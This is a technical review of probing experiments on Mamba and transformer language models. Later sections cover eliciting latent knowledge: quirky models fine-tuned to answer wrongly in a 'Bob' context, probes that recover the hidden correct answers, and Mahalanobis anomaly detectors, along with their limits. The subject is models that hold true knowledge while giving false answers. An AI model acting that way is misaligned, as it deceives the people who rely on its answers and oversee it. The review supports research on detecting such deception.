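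In document question answering at 2,000 tokens, however, a probe on Mamba-2 2.7B reaches only 34.5% at its best layer, compared with 69.5% for GPT-Neo. The position cannot be read linearly from the last token at any layer. The state may not have stored the position, or the last token's query may not have retrieved it.

GPT-Neo loses as much as Mamba-2.8B between the best layer and the last, so a large drop isn't specific to recurrent models. The last layer has to produce a next-token distribution, and a document's position doesn't help with that once the model has found the answer. The first version of the paper doesn't mention a separate test split. If the best layer was chosen on the same data used for the reported results, the drops are somewhat too large.

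### Which vector did the Mamba probes read?

Another result in the first version casts doubt on the Mamba rows of both tables. Hoang and colleagues report that in Mamba-2.8B, the vectors of adjacent layers have a cosine similarity near or below zero at some depths. In a residual stream this would be very odd. Since $x_{l+1} = x_l + F_l$, a cosine of zero requires

$$x_l \cdot (x_l + F_l) = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad x_l \cdot F_l = -\lVert x_l \rVert^2$$

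For the residual stream before and after a layer to be at right angles, the layer's update would have to contain an exact negative copy of the whole stream, cancelling what earlier layers had built up along that direction. A negative cosine would need an even larger reversal. One layer might do something like this, for example to remove the input token in a model with tied embeddings, but it would be strange for a network that refines its predictions gradually to do it regularly. Two successive mixer outputs can easily be at right angles, because nothing forces one layer's update to resemble the next.

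This suggests that the code may have saved each layer's mixer output instead of the residual stream. The first version doesn't link to code or state which tensor the probes used, so readers can't check directly. They also can't infer it from the usual tools, because the tensor saved for Mamba depends on which library ran the model and where the hook was. For transformers, *The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that the hidden states returned by Hugging Face's library are the residual stream after one attention and one MLP update.

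The revision provides an indirect check. It measures how smoothly the vectors change with depth by dividing a local variation by a global one. The local variation is how far each layer's vector lies, on average, from the midpoint of its two neighbours. The global variation is the standard deviation of each coordinate over all layers. Vectors that are unrelated from layer to layer give a ratio of about 1. A stream that adds a random update at each of 64 layers gives about 0.2. The first version lists what appear to be the same two quantities under the names "smoothness" and "stability", so we can calculate the ratio for both versions:

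| Model | First version (documents, 2,000 tokens) | Revision (seven datasets) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo-2.7B | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Mamba-2.8B | 0.59 | 0.13 |
| Mamba-2 2.7B | 0.63 | 0.15 |

The Mamba ratios fell by three quarters while the transformers' ratios stayed the same, so the different datasets can't explain the drop. The new values are as expected for a residual stream, and the old ones are much too high. Most likely, the first version used mixer outputs for the Mamba models and the revision uses the residual stream.

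If so, the last-layer accuracies for Mamba reflect only what the final layer added, while those for Pythia and GPT-Neo reflect everything the model had accumulated. In principle, a probe on the full stream could only do as well or better, at least at the layer that made the addition, because a linear map can't recover earlier layers' contributions from one update. The true gap between the architectures could therefore be smaller than the tables show.

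The revision, which averages over five transformers, nine recurrent models and six hybrids, still finds that answer locations are more accessible to a probe in transformers, so the direction of the difference seems to hold. But the transformers include Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which is far larger than any of the recurrent models, so model quality remains a confound. The hybrids also give strong results, which fits the evidence that their attention layers do most of the retrieval.

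### Compression across layers

"Compression" has two meanings in this literature. A recurrent mixer compresses the earlier text into its state $S$. Hoang and colleagues mostly measure something else, which is how many directions the token vectors of a text occupy in the residual stream at each layer. They use the effective rank. If the matrix of token vectors has singular values $\sigma_k$, and $p_k$ is each value's share of their sum, then

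$$\text{effective rank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k \log p_k\Big)$$

A matrix with ten equal singular values has an effective rank of 10, and a matrix in which one value is much larger than the others has an effective rank close to 1.

In the revision, effective rank at the output is 91% of its peak in Pythia-2.8B, but 30% in Mamba-2.8B and 36% in Mamba-2 2.7B. The late layers of these two Mamba models compress the tokens' vectors into fewer directions. But in DeltaNet and Gated DeltaNet, two other recurrent models, effective rank at the output stays above 90% of its peak, while in a version of Mamba-2 with some attention layers it falls to 29%. So a fixed-size state doesn't cause the late compression by itself.

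Hoang and colleagues also replaced many of the trained weights with random ones. With Gaussian weights, the recurrent models had an output rank of 0.71 of the maximum, compared with 0.23 for the transformers. With trained weights, the recurrent models had the lower rank, 0.27 compared with 0.42. The first version of the paper had attributed the models' behaviour across depth to "fundamental architectural properties rather than training artifacts". The newer result contradicts that for the late compression, which depends on what the models learned.

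A measure like this would be useful if it could pick the best layer without labels. In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) propose a family of such measures, based on entropy, on the curvature of the path from token to token, and on how little the vectors change when the input has typing errors. They find that autoregressive models, which predict the next token, have a "compression valley" at middle depth. Hoang and colleagues instead find high diversity in Mamba's middle layers.

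The two groups' different formulas may explain part of the disagreement. Skean and colleagues compute entropy from the squares of the singular values, which gives the largest ones more weight. For a matrix with one singular value of 10 and ten of 1, the effective rank above is 6.3, but squaring the values first reduces it to 1.7. In a model with one dominant coordinate, the choice of formula could decide whether a layer looks compressed. A probe can use a direction in which the vectors vary only slightly, so neither measure shows whether a particular property is readable, and validation accuracy is a safer guide for choosing a layer.

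### Intermediate layers on other tasks

Skean and colleagues tested the layers of Pythia-410M, Mamba-370M and the bidirectional transformer BERT on 32 tasks from the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark. These tasks represent each text as a single vector, which is then used for classification, clustering or reranking. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer beat the last one. The average improvement ranged from 2% to 16%, and the best layer was often near the middle.

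*Does Representation Matter?* (2024), an earlier study, reports average scores on 32 tasks from the same benchmark for two of its models. Mamba-130M scored 46.9% at the last layer and 50.9% at the best one, and Pythia-410M scored 49.8% and 53.3%. The gains of 4.0 and 3.5 points are similar, so the advantage of an earlier layer looks like a shared property of language models, not a consequence of recurrence. Because the models differ in size, their absolute scores are weak evidence about the architectures. Choosing the best layer by its score on these same tasks also slightly inflates both gains.

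The two papers describe Mamba's geometry differently. In the 2024 study, Mamba-370M's measures are more stable across layers than Pythia's. In *Layer by Layer*, Mamba and Pythia both change markedly across layers, while BERT is stable. The descriptions may differ only because "stable" is relative to the models being compared, and *Layer by Layer* adds BERT.

In *Is Mamba Capable of In-Context Learning?*, Grazzi, Siems and colleagues (2024) studied how a model's answer improves from layer to layer when the model has to learn a task from its prompt. They trained Mamba and transformer models of about 9.5 million parameters each on regression problems. Each prompt lists inputs and outputs of an unknown function, then a new input whose output the model has to predict.

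Their probe is closer to a lens than to an ordinary linear probe. They applied the model's own output step $g$ to each intermediate vector, which gives a single number, and then corrected its scale and offset:

$$\hat y_l = a_l\, g(x_l) + b_l$$

For each of 128 tasks, Grazzi and colleagues fitted the probe's two parameters per layer, $a_l$ and $b_l$, on 10 examples and measured the error on 40 others. With so few parameters, the probe can hardly learn the function itself, but it also misses any information in a direction that $g$ ignores.

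On linear functions, each layer removed a roughly constant fraction of the remaining error in both architectures. On small neural networks, the error also fell gradually after the first few layers. On decision trees, it stayed high for more than half the layers in both models. A sweep over the first half of the network would therefore find good predictions for linear functions but almost none for decision trees.

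Grazzi and colleagues interpret the gradual improvement as a form of iterative optimisation, but call their evidence preliminary. Both models beat 24 steps of ordinary gradient descent on linear regression, so they aren't simply running that algorithm with one step per layer. The gradual improvement still supports the broader view that Mamba, like a transformer, builds up its prediction over many layers.

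The best layer also changed with the length of the prompt. When Grazzi and colleagues gave Mamba prompts with 160 examples, after training on prompts with 40, the error fell through the intermediate layers and then rose towards the output. A researcher who chose the layer using short prompts would have picked one near the end and missed the better predictions in the middle. Validation prompts should therefore be about as long as the test prompts.

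### How information moves to the next token

In a transformer, the natural place to probe for information about a word is the word's last token, or the end of the prompt, where the model has to use that information. In Mamba, the word's last token can be one token too early.

The reason is the short convolution in front of the state-space model. Let $z_{t,e}$ be the input to channel $e$ at position $t$. The value that enters the state-space model is, leaving out a bias,

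$$u_{t,e} = \text{SiLU}\big(w_{e,0}\,z_{t,e} + w_{e,1}\,z_{t-1,e} + w_{e,2}\,z_{t-2,e} + w_{e,3}\,z_{t-3,e}\big)$$

where SiLU is a smooth nonlinear function and the four weights are learned separately for each channel. If $w_{e,0}$ is close to zero and $w_{e,1}$ is large, the channel ignores the current token and writes the previous one. Suppose "Paris" is the fifth token. This channel then writes "Paris" into the state at position 6, and a probe on the state at position 5 finds no trace of it there.

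The residual stream at position 5 still starts from the embedding of "Paris", so a probe for the word's identity should work there in the early layers. A probe at position 5 is more likely to miss anything the model computes by combining neighbouring tokens, which may first appear at position 6.

RWKV's token shift has a similar effect to Mamba's convolution, but reaches back only one token at a time. In both architectures, this reach adds up across layers. Mamba's convolutions alone can move information three positions per layer, or 192 positions in a 64-layer model. RWKV has two shifts per layer, so a 32-layer model can move information 64 positions. A successful probe a few tokens after a word therefore doesn't prove that the recurrent state carried the information there.

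Wang and colleagues found a clear case of the delay in Mamba-130M. They studied induction, in which a model that has seen token A followed by token B predicts B when A appears again. For example, after "Mary Poe left. Then Mary", it should predict "Poe". They used path patching, which replaces the signal along one internal route with the signal from a changed prompt while holding the other routes fixed, then measures the effect on the output.

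Patching the recurrent state just before the second A had by far the largest effect in layer 17 of 24. In that layer, the important information entered the state at the position after B ("left" in the example). Wang and colleagues then patched the inputs to the convolution at that position. Changing the contribution of either A or B greatly reduced the score of the right answer. So at "left", the convolution combines "Mary" and "Poe", and the layer stores the pair.

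A transformer does the same task without the delay. One attention head copies information about A to B's position, and a second head attends to B when A appears again. A probe for the pair should therefore work at "Poe" in Pythia, but a probe on Mamba's layer 17 state may work only from "left" onwards.

Wang and colleagues call this the "off-by-one" motif and don't know why it arises. The convolution already covers both A and B at B's position, so the architecture doesn't require the delay. The evidence comes from one small model and mainly one task, although preliminary results on a name-tracking task showed the same pattern. This is enough reason to include the next position in a probing experiment, but not to assume that every Mamba layer writes late.

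### When a subject reaches the last token

Endy, Grosbard and colleagues (2025), in *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow*, studied the other natural position, the end of the prompt. They used 672 facts that all their main models completed correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by", where "Beats Music" is the subject and "is owned by" expresses the relation. They cut the connection from particular tokens to the last one in nine consecutive layers and measured how much the probability of the right answer changed.

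A Mamba layer's output is a weighted sum over past inputs, so researchers can remove an earlier position's contribution to the last token's output by setting that position's weight to zero. The rest of the sum is unchanged.

Cutting off the subject did the most damage in the late-intermediate layers of Mamba, Mamba-2 and GPT-2. Before those layers, a probe at the last token will probably find little about the subject, even if the model has learned the fact well. The exact layer is uncertain because each window spans nine layers, which is 37.5% of the 24-layer Mamba-130M and 14% of Mamba-2.8B. Endy and colleagues plot each result at the first layer of its window, so the critical layer can be up to eight layers later than the plot shows.

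GPT-2 depended on the relation tokens in its earliest layers and less and less after that, while the Mamba models depended on them only in later layers. A probe for the type of question, such as whether the prompt asks for an owner or a capital, might therefore succeed at the last token at a much earlier layer in GPT-2 than in Mamba.

The convolution complicates this comparison because Endy and colleagues cut connections in the state-space model, which come after the convolution. The input at "is" can already contain part of "Music", so cutting off the subject's own positions leaves some subject information, and cutting off the relation tokens removes some of it. If Mamba writes the subject one token late, as it does in the induction task, part of its apparent reliance on the relation in later layers could be reliance on the subject. Cutting off only the first relation token and comparing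 the effect with that of cutting off the others would help separate the two.

Endy and colleagues also found that information travels from the subject to the last token mostly through slowly decaying channels. Cutting only the slowest-decaying third of channels had about the same effect as cutting all of them, while cutting the fastest-decaying third had almost no effect. This would be expected if the state has to retain the subject until the end of the prompt.

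In one experiment on the original Mamba, cutting the last token's connection to itself in the final nine layers raised the probability of the right answer to nearly 1, regardless of how likely it was before. This result has no good explanation yet, but the last token apparently contributes something in those layers that makes the right answer less likely. This is another reason not to rely on the last layer alone.

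### Testing several positions at once

A reasonable experiment for probing Mamba for a fact about a named subject uses vectors from the subject's last token, the next three tokens, and the last token of the prompt. The three tokens after the subject match the reach of one convolution. Mamba-2.8B has 65 vectors at each of these five positions, so the experiment needs 325 probes. Saving the vectors for 1,000 prompts takes about 3.3 GB in 32-bit precision, and each probe trains in seconds. The separate test set is even more important with so many probes to choose from.

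The tokens after the subject should be the same in all prompts, or at least unrelated to the label. If companies are usually followed by "is owned by" and cities by "is located in", a probe at the third token after the subject can distinguish companies from cities without any information from the subject. The probe on $x_0$ at the same position reveals this kind of shortcut.

Averaging the vectors of all tokens avoids choosing a position, but it dilutes information present at only a few tokens. Hoang and colleagues compared the two methods on GPT-Neo and Pythia and found that the last token did as well as the average or better. They describe this check only for transformers. In a recurrent model, the last token receives only what its own query retrieves from the state, so the average could work better for properties that the final question doesn't concern.

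## Probing for knowledge that the model's answer does not show

A probe that locates a document in a prompt recovers something the researcher already knows. Probes would be more useful when the researcher doesn't know the answer and can't rely on the model to give it. Christiano, Cotra and Xu posed this problem in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021). In their main thought experiment, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault while people watch through a camera. If a thief takes the diamond and puts a photograph of it in front of the camera, the people see nothing wrong, but the system's internal vectors may still contain information about the theft.

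A probe trained on cases that people can check might learn to detect whether the diamond is there, or only whether a person watching the camera would believe it is. The two agree in every case that people can check, so the training labels can't separate them. EleutherAI, the research group of Paulo, Marshall and Belrose, describes a more practical version of the problem, in which training a model to write text that people rate highly may teach it to produce pleasing stories that people can't distinguish from the truth.

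### The quirky-model test

To test a solution, researchers need a model that has the right answer available but gives a wrong one, on questions they can check themselves. Mallen and Belrose (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, made such models by fine-tuning transformers on 12 sets of questions. Each question names a character, and the model learns to answer correctly when the name is "Alice" and to make a systematic error when it is "Bob".

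The published collection *Quirky Models and Datasets* includes examples about capital cities. Alice and Bob both accept Altdorf as the capital of Uri in Switzerland. Bob also accepts Kaneyama as the capital of Kagoshima in Japan, which Alice correctly rejects. Only questions like the one about Kaneyama, where Alice and Bob disagree, can show whether a probe follows the truth or Bob's answer.

Each question also has a difficulty score. For capitals, the score seems to be minus the base-10 logarithm of the city's population, so small towns count as hard. This is inferred from Altdorf's score of −3.94, which corresponds to about 8,700 people.

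The main test trains a probe on easy Alice questions, which stand for cases where people can check the answer and the model is truthful. It then applies the probe to hard Bob questions, which stand for cases where people can't check the answer and the model isn't truthful. The score is the AUROC against the correct answers. On questions where the two characters disagree, a probe that tracks the truth scores near 1 and one that tracks Bob's answers scores near 0.

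### How each probe finds its direction

Difference-in-means, the simplest method, needs only the average vectors of the true and the false training statements, $\mu_{+}$ and $\mu_{-}$:

$$w = \mu_{+} - \mu_{-}, \qquad s(x) = w \cdot x$$

A higher score $s(x)$ means that the statement is more likely to be true.

For example, let each vector have two entries, one that follows the truth and one that follows the answer the model is about to give. Two true Alice statements lie at (3, 1) and (1, 1), and two false ones at (−1, −1) and (−3, −1). The averages are (2, 1) and (−2, −1), so $w$ = (4, 2). In a Bob context the upcoming answer is reversed, which puts a true statement at (2, −1) and a false one at (−2, 1). Their scores are 6 and −6, so the probe still scores the true statement higher.

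At a later layer, the upcoming answer might be the larger of the two entries, with averages of (1, 3) and (−1, −3). Then $w$ = (2, 6), and a true statement in a Bob context, at (1, −3), scores −16, so the probe follows Bob's answer instead of the truth. Both probes are perfect on Alice's questions, so accuracy on the training data does not distinguish them. To reduce this risk, Mallen and Belrose read an early layer, the first at which a probe does nearly as well on Alice's easy questions as at any layer. Paulo and colleagues use the same rule.

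Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) also takes into account how much the vectors vary within each class:

$$w = \Sigma^{-1}(\mu_{+} - \mu_{-})$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the vectors around their class averages. LDA gives less weight to entries that vary a lot among statements of the same class. This can improve the score on the training questions but worsen the transfer to Bob's. In the early-layer example, suppose the entry for the truth has a variance of 1, the entry for the upcoming answer has a variance of 0.05, and the two are uncorrelated. Then $w$ = (4, 40), and a true statement in a Bob context scores −32 because LDA gives the upcoming answer ten times the weight of the truth.

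Logistic regression fits $w$ and $b$ to maximize the probability of the training labels, where the probability of "true" is $\sigma(w \cdot x + b)$ and $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Like LDA, it can favour whatever best separates the training examples.

Other methods use contrast pairs, which present each question with both possible answers and produce two vectors, $x^{+}$ and $x^{-}$. Logistic regression can be trained on such pairs with labels. Burns and colleagues proposed two methods in 2022 that find a direction without labels. Contrast-consistent search (CCS) looks for a probe with output $p(x)$ between 0 and 1 that minimises

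$$\big[p(x^{+}) - (1 - p(x^{-}))\big]^2 + \min\big(p(x^{+}),\, p(x^{-})\big)^2$$

averaged over the pairs. The first term requires the two probabilities to add up to 1, because exactly one of the answers is right. The second penalises a probe that gives 0.5 to everything. Outputs of 0.9 and 0.2 cost 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while two outputs of 0.5 cost 0.25.

Contrastive representation clustering (CRC) takes the difference $x^{+} - x^{-}$ for each pair and finds the direction along which these differences vary most. Neither CCS nor CRC determines which end of its direction corresponds to "true", so a researcher needs at least a few labels to fix the sign.

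### The replication on Mamba

Paulo and colleagues repeated the experiment on Mamba-2.8B and the transformer BTLM-3B. They used a version of Mamba trained on the same text collection as BTLM, SlimPajama, so that BTLM is a matched transformer. For each of eleven tasks, they fine-tuned one copy of each model with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and learns a small low-rank correction to them. The probes read the residual stream, not the recurrent state.

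The average AUROCs on hard Bob questions were:

| Method | Mamba-2.8B | BTLM-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Difference-in-means | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Logistic regression | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| LDA | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| CCS | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| CRC | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| CRC, trained on all contexts | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| CCS, trained on all contexts | 0.54 | 0.54 |

For logistic regression on contrast pairs, the paper's main table gives BTLM a score of 0.52, but this report uses 0.71, the average of its scores on the eleven tasks in the appendix. A score of 0.52 would put the transformer close to guessing and 24 points behind Mamba, while 0.71 puts it 5 points behind. BTLM's score on squaring, the last of those tasks, is 0.52, so someone probably copied the number from the wrong column. The conference version by Paulo and colleagues repeats the error.

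Even the remaining differences are weak evidence that probes work better on Mamba. With difference-in-means, probes score higher on Mamba for six tasks and lower for five. Most of Mamba's average lead comes from a set of science questions, where the scores are 0.91 for Mamba and 0.67 for BTLM. Without that task, the averages are 0.77 and 0.76. With logistic regression, Mamba leads on ten of the eleven tasks, but nearly half of the average gap comes from multiplication (0.83 against 0.48). Each task has only one fine-tuned model per architecture, so a difference on a single task could also be due to chance in the fine-tuning.

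Difference-in-means does best on both models, and LDA does worse than the other methods that use labels. This fits the earlier example, in which LDA gave more weight to a consistent signal that reversed under Bob. LDA's lower performance may also reflect overfitting, because it has to estimate about 3.3 million covariances for a residual stream of width 2,560, while difference-in-means needs only two averages.

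CCS drops nearly to chance when its training pairs come from both characters' contexts. The truth, Bob's answer and the model's upcoming answer each hold for exactly one member of every pair, so without labels CCS has no way to single out the truth. But the lack of labels doesn't fully explain the drop, because CRC also has none and loses only two points. On Mamba's science questions, CCS falls from 0.93 to 0.51 while CRC stays at 0.93. The direction with the most variation, which CRC uses, was evidently still a good guide to the truth there, but CCS failed to find it.

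### Did the models learn Bob's errors?

A probe shows hidden knowledge only if the model's answer is wrong. If a fine-tuned model still answers Bob's questions correctly, a probe that scores 0.9 has found only what the model's answers already show.

Two rows in the appendix tables, "LM on AH" and "LM on BH", help to check this. They appear to give the AUROC of the model's own answers against the correct labels, for hard Alice questions and hard Bob questions respectively. If the scores were against Bob's labels, the values below 0.5 would be hard to explain, since fine-tuning taught the model to give Bob's answers. The table below compares these rows for Mamba with the difference-in-means probes, starting with the tasks on which Mamba's answers worsened most under Bob.

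| Task | Mamba's answers, Alice | Mamba's answers, Bob | Probe on Mamba, Bob | Probe on BTLM, Bob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtraction | 0.91 | 0.21 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Authors | 0.87 | 0.21 | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| Addition | 0.81 | 0.31 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| Hemisphere | 0.96 | 0.65 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Squaring | 0.77 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| Multiplication | 0.63 | 0.49 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Sentiment | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
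| Science questions | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.67 |
| Capitals | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Language inference | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| Modular addition | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.55 |

BTLM's own answers follow almost the same pattern as Mamba's. On both models, the fine-tuning clearly worked for the subtraction, authors and addition tasks, because the answers under Bob point away from the truth. The probes recover much of the right answer on these tasks, averaging 0.74 on Mamba and 0.72 on BTLM. These tasks are the experiment's best evidence that a recurrent model can keep a correct answer in its residual stream while giving a wrong one.

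A high score under Bob doesn't by itself prove that the fine-tuning failed, because Alice and Bob agree on some questions. If Bob's label is "true" for a share $p$ of the true statements and a share $q$ of the false ones, a model that always gives Bob's answer has an AUROC against the correct labels of

$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(p - q)$$

With $p = 0.8$ and $q = 0.2$, this is 0.8. For their plots of transfer between the two characters, Paulo and colleagues count only the questions on which the labels differ. They don't say whether they also do this for the averages in their tables.

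The uncertainty hardly matters for capitals. Mamba scores 0.91 under both names, so either it didn't learn Bob's errors or those errors rarely contradict the truth. Either way, there is little hidden knowledge to find. The first explanation is more likely, because Mallen and Belrose report that the errors on capitals were hard to teach. They report the same for the errors on authors, but Mamba did learn those, since it scores 0.21 there. The probe on capitals scores 0.84, which is lower than the model's own answers, so it can't be counted as a success.

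### Two different failures, and one suspicious success

The probes score close to chance on both modular addition and squaring. On modular addition, Mamba scores only 0.59 under Alice, when it is supposed to be truthful, so it has little knowledge for a probe to find. On squaring, it scores 0.77 under Alice, so it can often recognise a correct square, yet all the probes score between 0.48 and 0.52 under Bob. BTLM has the same problem: it scores 0.76 under Alice, but its probes score between 0.47 and 0.54.

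A probe for squaring could fail because the model handles easy and hard squares differently. The model may have memorised small squares such as 12² and may have to check larger ones another way, such as by looking at the last digit. A direction fitted to the memorised cases would then not work on the rest. Testing the same probe on hard Alice questions would show whether the failure comes from the difficulty or from the change of character.

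Multiplication raises the opposite question, because the probe on Mamba scores 0.87 on Bob's hard questions while the model's own answers to Alice's hard questions score only 0.63. The vectors might contain knowledge that Mamba doesn't use even when it is meant to answer correctly. Or they might contain simple clues, such as the size of the proposed answer, that separate right products from wrong ones, in which case the probe has partly learned the task itself. The second explanation is harder to dismiss given the scores on BTLM, which range from 0.31 for LDA to 0.85 for difference-in-means on the same task. The methods would probably agree more if BTLM had a single clear direction for "this product is correct".

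### How much of the gap the probes close

A probe's average score depends on how many of the tasks were already easy for the model. Mallen and Belrose therefore also report how much of the gap between the model's own AUROC under Alice and under Bob a probe recovers. For example, if the model's AUROC is 0.9 under Alice and 0.3 under Bob, a probe that scores 0.75 under Bob recovers 0.45 of the 0.6 gap, or 75%. Their best method across a range of transformers was logistic regression on contrast pairs, which recovered 89% of the gap, and 75% when the test questions were harder than the training questions.

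The appendix of Paulo and colleagues gives the numbers needed to do the same calculation for their models. Averaged over the eleven tasks, Mamba's answers score 0.84 under Alice and 0.59 under Bob, and BTLM's score 0.83 and 0.58.

| Method | Mamba-2.8B | BTLM-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Difference-in-means | 76% | 70% |
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs | 67% | 51% |

With the misprinted 0.52, the second figure for BTLM would be negative. With the corrected figures, the best probe on Mamba is at about the level Mallen and Belrose found on transformers. Their best method isn't the best one here for either architecture, so several methods are worth trying on a new recurrent model. The percentages still include tasks like capitals, where there was no gap to close, and small changes in the averages shift them by several points.

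### Is the probe reading the truth or Alice's answer?

In these models, "what is true" and "what Alice would answer" always have the same label. Fine-tuning may have taught the model to compute both characters' answers to every question and use the name to choose between them. A probe trained on Alice's questions could then be reading Alice's answer rather than the truth, and the model would compute that answer on Bob's questions too.

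Paulo and colleagues report that transfer also works in the other direction, for probes trained in Bob's contexts and tested in Alice's. If those probes keep following Bob's labels, the residual stream contains both answers in both contexts, and a probe would return whichever answer its training labels picked out. In the diamond problem, the labels are wrong in the cases that matter most. The quirky test doesn't reproduce this, because Alice's training labels are always correct.

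Using LoRA to create the errors may also make the test easier than the real problem. LoRA leaves the original weights in place and adds a small correction, so the model probably keeps almost all of the computation that produces the right answer. A model that gives false answers because its original training text contained them, or because years of user ratings favoured them, might have no separate true answer to find. One could test this on Mamba with existing methods, by comparing LoRA with full fine-tuning and by continuing to fine-tune long after the model has learned Bob's errors. If the probe scores fall with longer training, the published scores are specific to light fine-tuning.

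### Detecting that something is different

A probe estimates the right answer to each question. Mallen and Belrose also tried an anomaly detector, which only flags questions that the model seems to process in an unusual way. Paulo and colleagues built the same detector for Mamba:

1. Train a probe on easy Alice questions at every layer.
2. For each question, collect the outputs of all the probes, as log-odds, in one vector $x$ with one entry per layer. (This $x$ isn't the residual stream.)
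3. Fit a Gaussian distribution, with mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, to these vectors for the easy Alice questions.
4. For a new question, compute the Mahalanobis distance from that distribution:

$$d(x) = \sqrt{(x-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(x-\mu)}$$

A large distance means that the pattern of outputs across the layers differs from the patterns for Alice's easy questions. The final score is the AUROC for separating hard Bob questions from hard Alice questions. Both groups are hard, so the detector can't succeed just by detecting difficulty.

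The distance accounts for correlations between layers, which matters if a model forms the right answer first and then replaces it. For example, two layers might have probe outputs that both have mean 0 and standard deviation 2 on Alice's questions, with a correlation of 0.9. The distance is then 1.0 for a question with outputs (2, 2), which is ordinary, and 4.5 for a question with outputs (2, −2), although each output is just as common by itself. In the second case, the earlier layer's probe rates the statement as true and the later layer's probe rates it as false, which rarely happens on Alice's questions.

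With difference-in-means probes, the detector averages 0.82 on Mamba and 0.85 on BTLM. The main table also gives 0.82 for Mamba with LDA probes, as does the conference version, but the eleven scores in the appendix average 0.79. Using that average, Mamba's LDA score is 6 points below BTLM's instead of 3.

The average gap is small, but the detectors differ more on many individual tasks. With difference-in-means, BTLM's detector scores between 0.99 and 1.00 on seven tasks, where Mamba's averages 0.90. On the other four (capitals, authors, science questions and squaring), Mamba's detector is better, averaging 0.69 against 0.59, though neither would be much use in practice.

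The difference between an AUROC of 0.90 and 0.998, BTLM's average on those seven tasks, is greater than it looks. If the distances for the two characters followed bell curves of equal width, a detector that wrongly flagged 1% of Alice's questions would catch about 30% of Bob's at an AUROC of 0.90 and about 96% at 0.998.

Mamba may score lower than BTLM because it has more layers. Its 64 layers give vectors with 64 entries, so fitting a Gaussian requires estimating 2,144 numbers, compared with 560 for BTLM's 32 layers. With the same number of easy Alice questions, Mamba's estimate is noisier, and neighbouring layers with nearly identical outputs make $\Sigma^{-1}$ especially sensitive to noise. Using every second layer of Mamba would give both models vectors of the same length. If Mamba's scores then rose towards BTLM's, the architecture would have little to do with the gap.

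A high detector score also doesn't show that the model is giving a false answer. On modular addition, both models answer as accurately under Bob as under Alice, yet the detector scores 1.00 on BTLM and 0.88 on Mamba. The name alone can't explain these scores, because the name also differs on capitals, where the scores are 0.56 and 0.63. More likely, fine-tuning taught the models to treat Bob's sums differently, and the detector picks up that difference whether or not the answers get worse. A useful control would be a third character, "Carol", who has her own way of answering but always answers correctly. If the detector flags Carol's questions as often as Bob's, it detects unfamiliar processing, and a person would still have to check whether the answers are false.

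Mallen and Belrose report an AUROC of 0.95 for this kind of detector on their transformers, compared with 0.85 for BTLM. This gap between transformers is larger than the gap between BTLM and Mamba, so the choice of model and the details of fine-tuning seem to matter at least as much as recurrence.

### Newer methods on transformers

Research on latent knowledge in transformers has moved beyond linear probes. *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes LatentQA and Activation Oracles, which train a decoder to interpret a model's internal vectors, and proposes training a second personality inside the model itself to reveal what the first one leaves out. A decoder for residual-stream vectors should be easy to adapt to Mamba, but a second personality in a recurrent model could use only what the fixed-size state had kept of the earlier text. *MechELK* (2026) applies sparse autoencoders to Llama-3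 and Mistral models, using 1,200 factual questions with quirky variants, among other benchmarks. It measures the share of answers that match the truth, which depends on a threshold, so its results can't be compared directly with the AUROCs for Mamba. Recurrent models have had less attention, and *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (ICML 2026) calls their interpretability "relatively underexplored". The 2023 datasets are still a good choice for a direct comparison, provided that the researcher first confirms that each fine-tuned model gives Bob's answers on the questions where he and Alice disagree.

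## Reading the recurrent state itself

The probes on quirky models used the residual stream to recover correct answers that the models didn't give. Only the part of the recurrent state that the current token's query retrieves reaches the residual stream, so a lens or probe on $x$ can miss the rest. Paulo and colleagues left the state itself to future work and suggested trying to extract latent knowledge or predictions from it.

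*Beyond State Capacity* (2026) points out that in Mamba, the query depends only on what enters the layer's state-space model at the current position. Suppose a text gives the code of Anna's locker and then describes her lunch. While the model processes the description of lunch, its queries are unlikely to retrieve the code. A probe on $x$ at "sandwich" could therefore fail even though the model would retrieve the code from the state if asked for it. A probe at the code's position would probably succeed, but it would show only that the code was in the text, not that the model still holds it.

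### Interference and decay in a two-column state

Suppose a two-column state, with no decay for now, stores a value $v_1$ under the key (1, 0) and a value $v_2$ under (0, 1). The query (1, 0) returns exactly $v_1$, and (0, 1) returns exactly $v_2$, because the keys are at right angles.

Now add $v_3$ under the key (0.6, 0.8), which overlaps with both of the others. The state becomes

$$S = \big(\,v_1 + 0.6\,v_3 \;\;\; v_2 + 0.8\,v_3\,\big)$$

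and the query (1, 0) returns $v_1 + 0.6\,v_3$. If the values are 3, 5 and 10, the state is (9, 13) and the first query returns 9 instead of 3. The values 9, 13 and 0 would have produced the same state, so no probe of any kind could tell the two cases apart. Two numbers can't determine three arbitrary ones. The same holds when each value is a long vector, since the state then has two columns for three unknown columns.

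Values in real models have structure, which makes them much easier to identify. If each value is a token embedding, the reading $v_1 + 0.6\,v_3$ is still closest to $v_1$ as long as the embeddings have similar lengths and point in different directions. A state can therefore hold more tokens than it has columns, though some will occasionally be misread.

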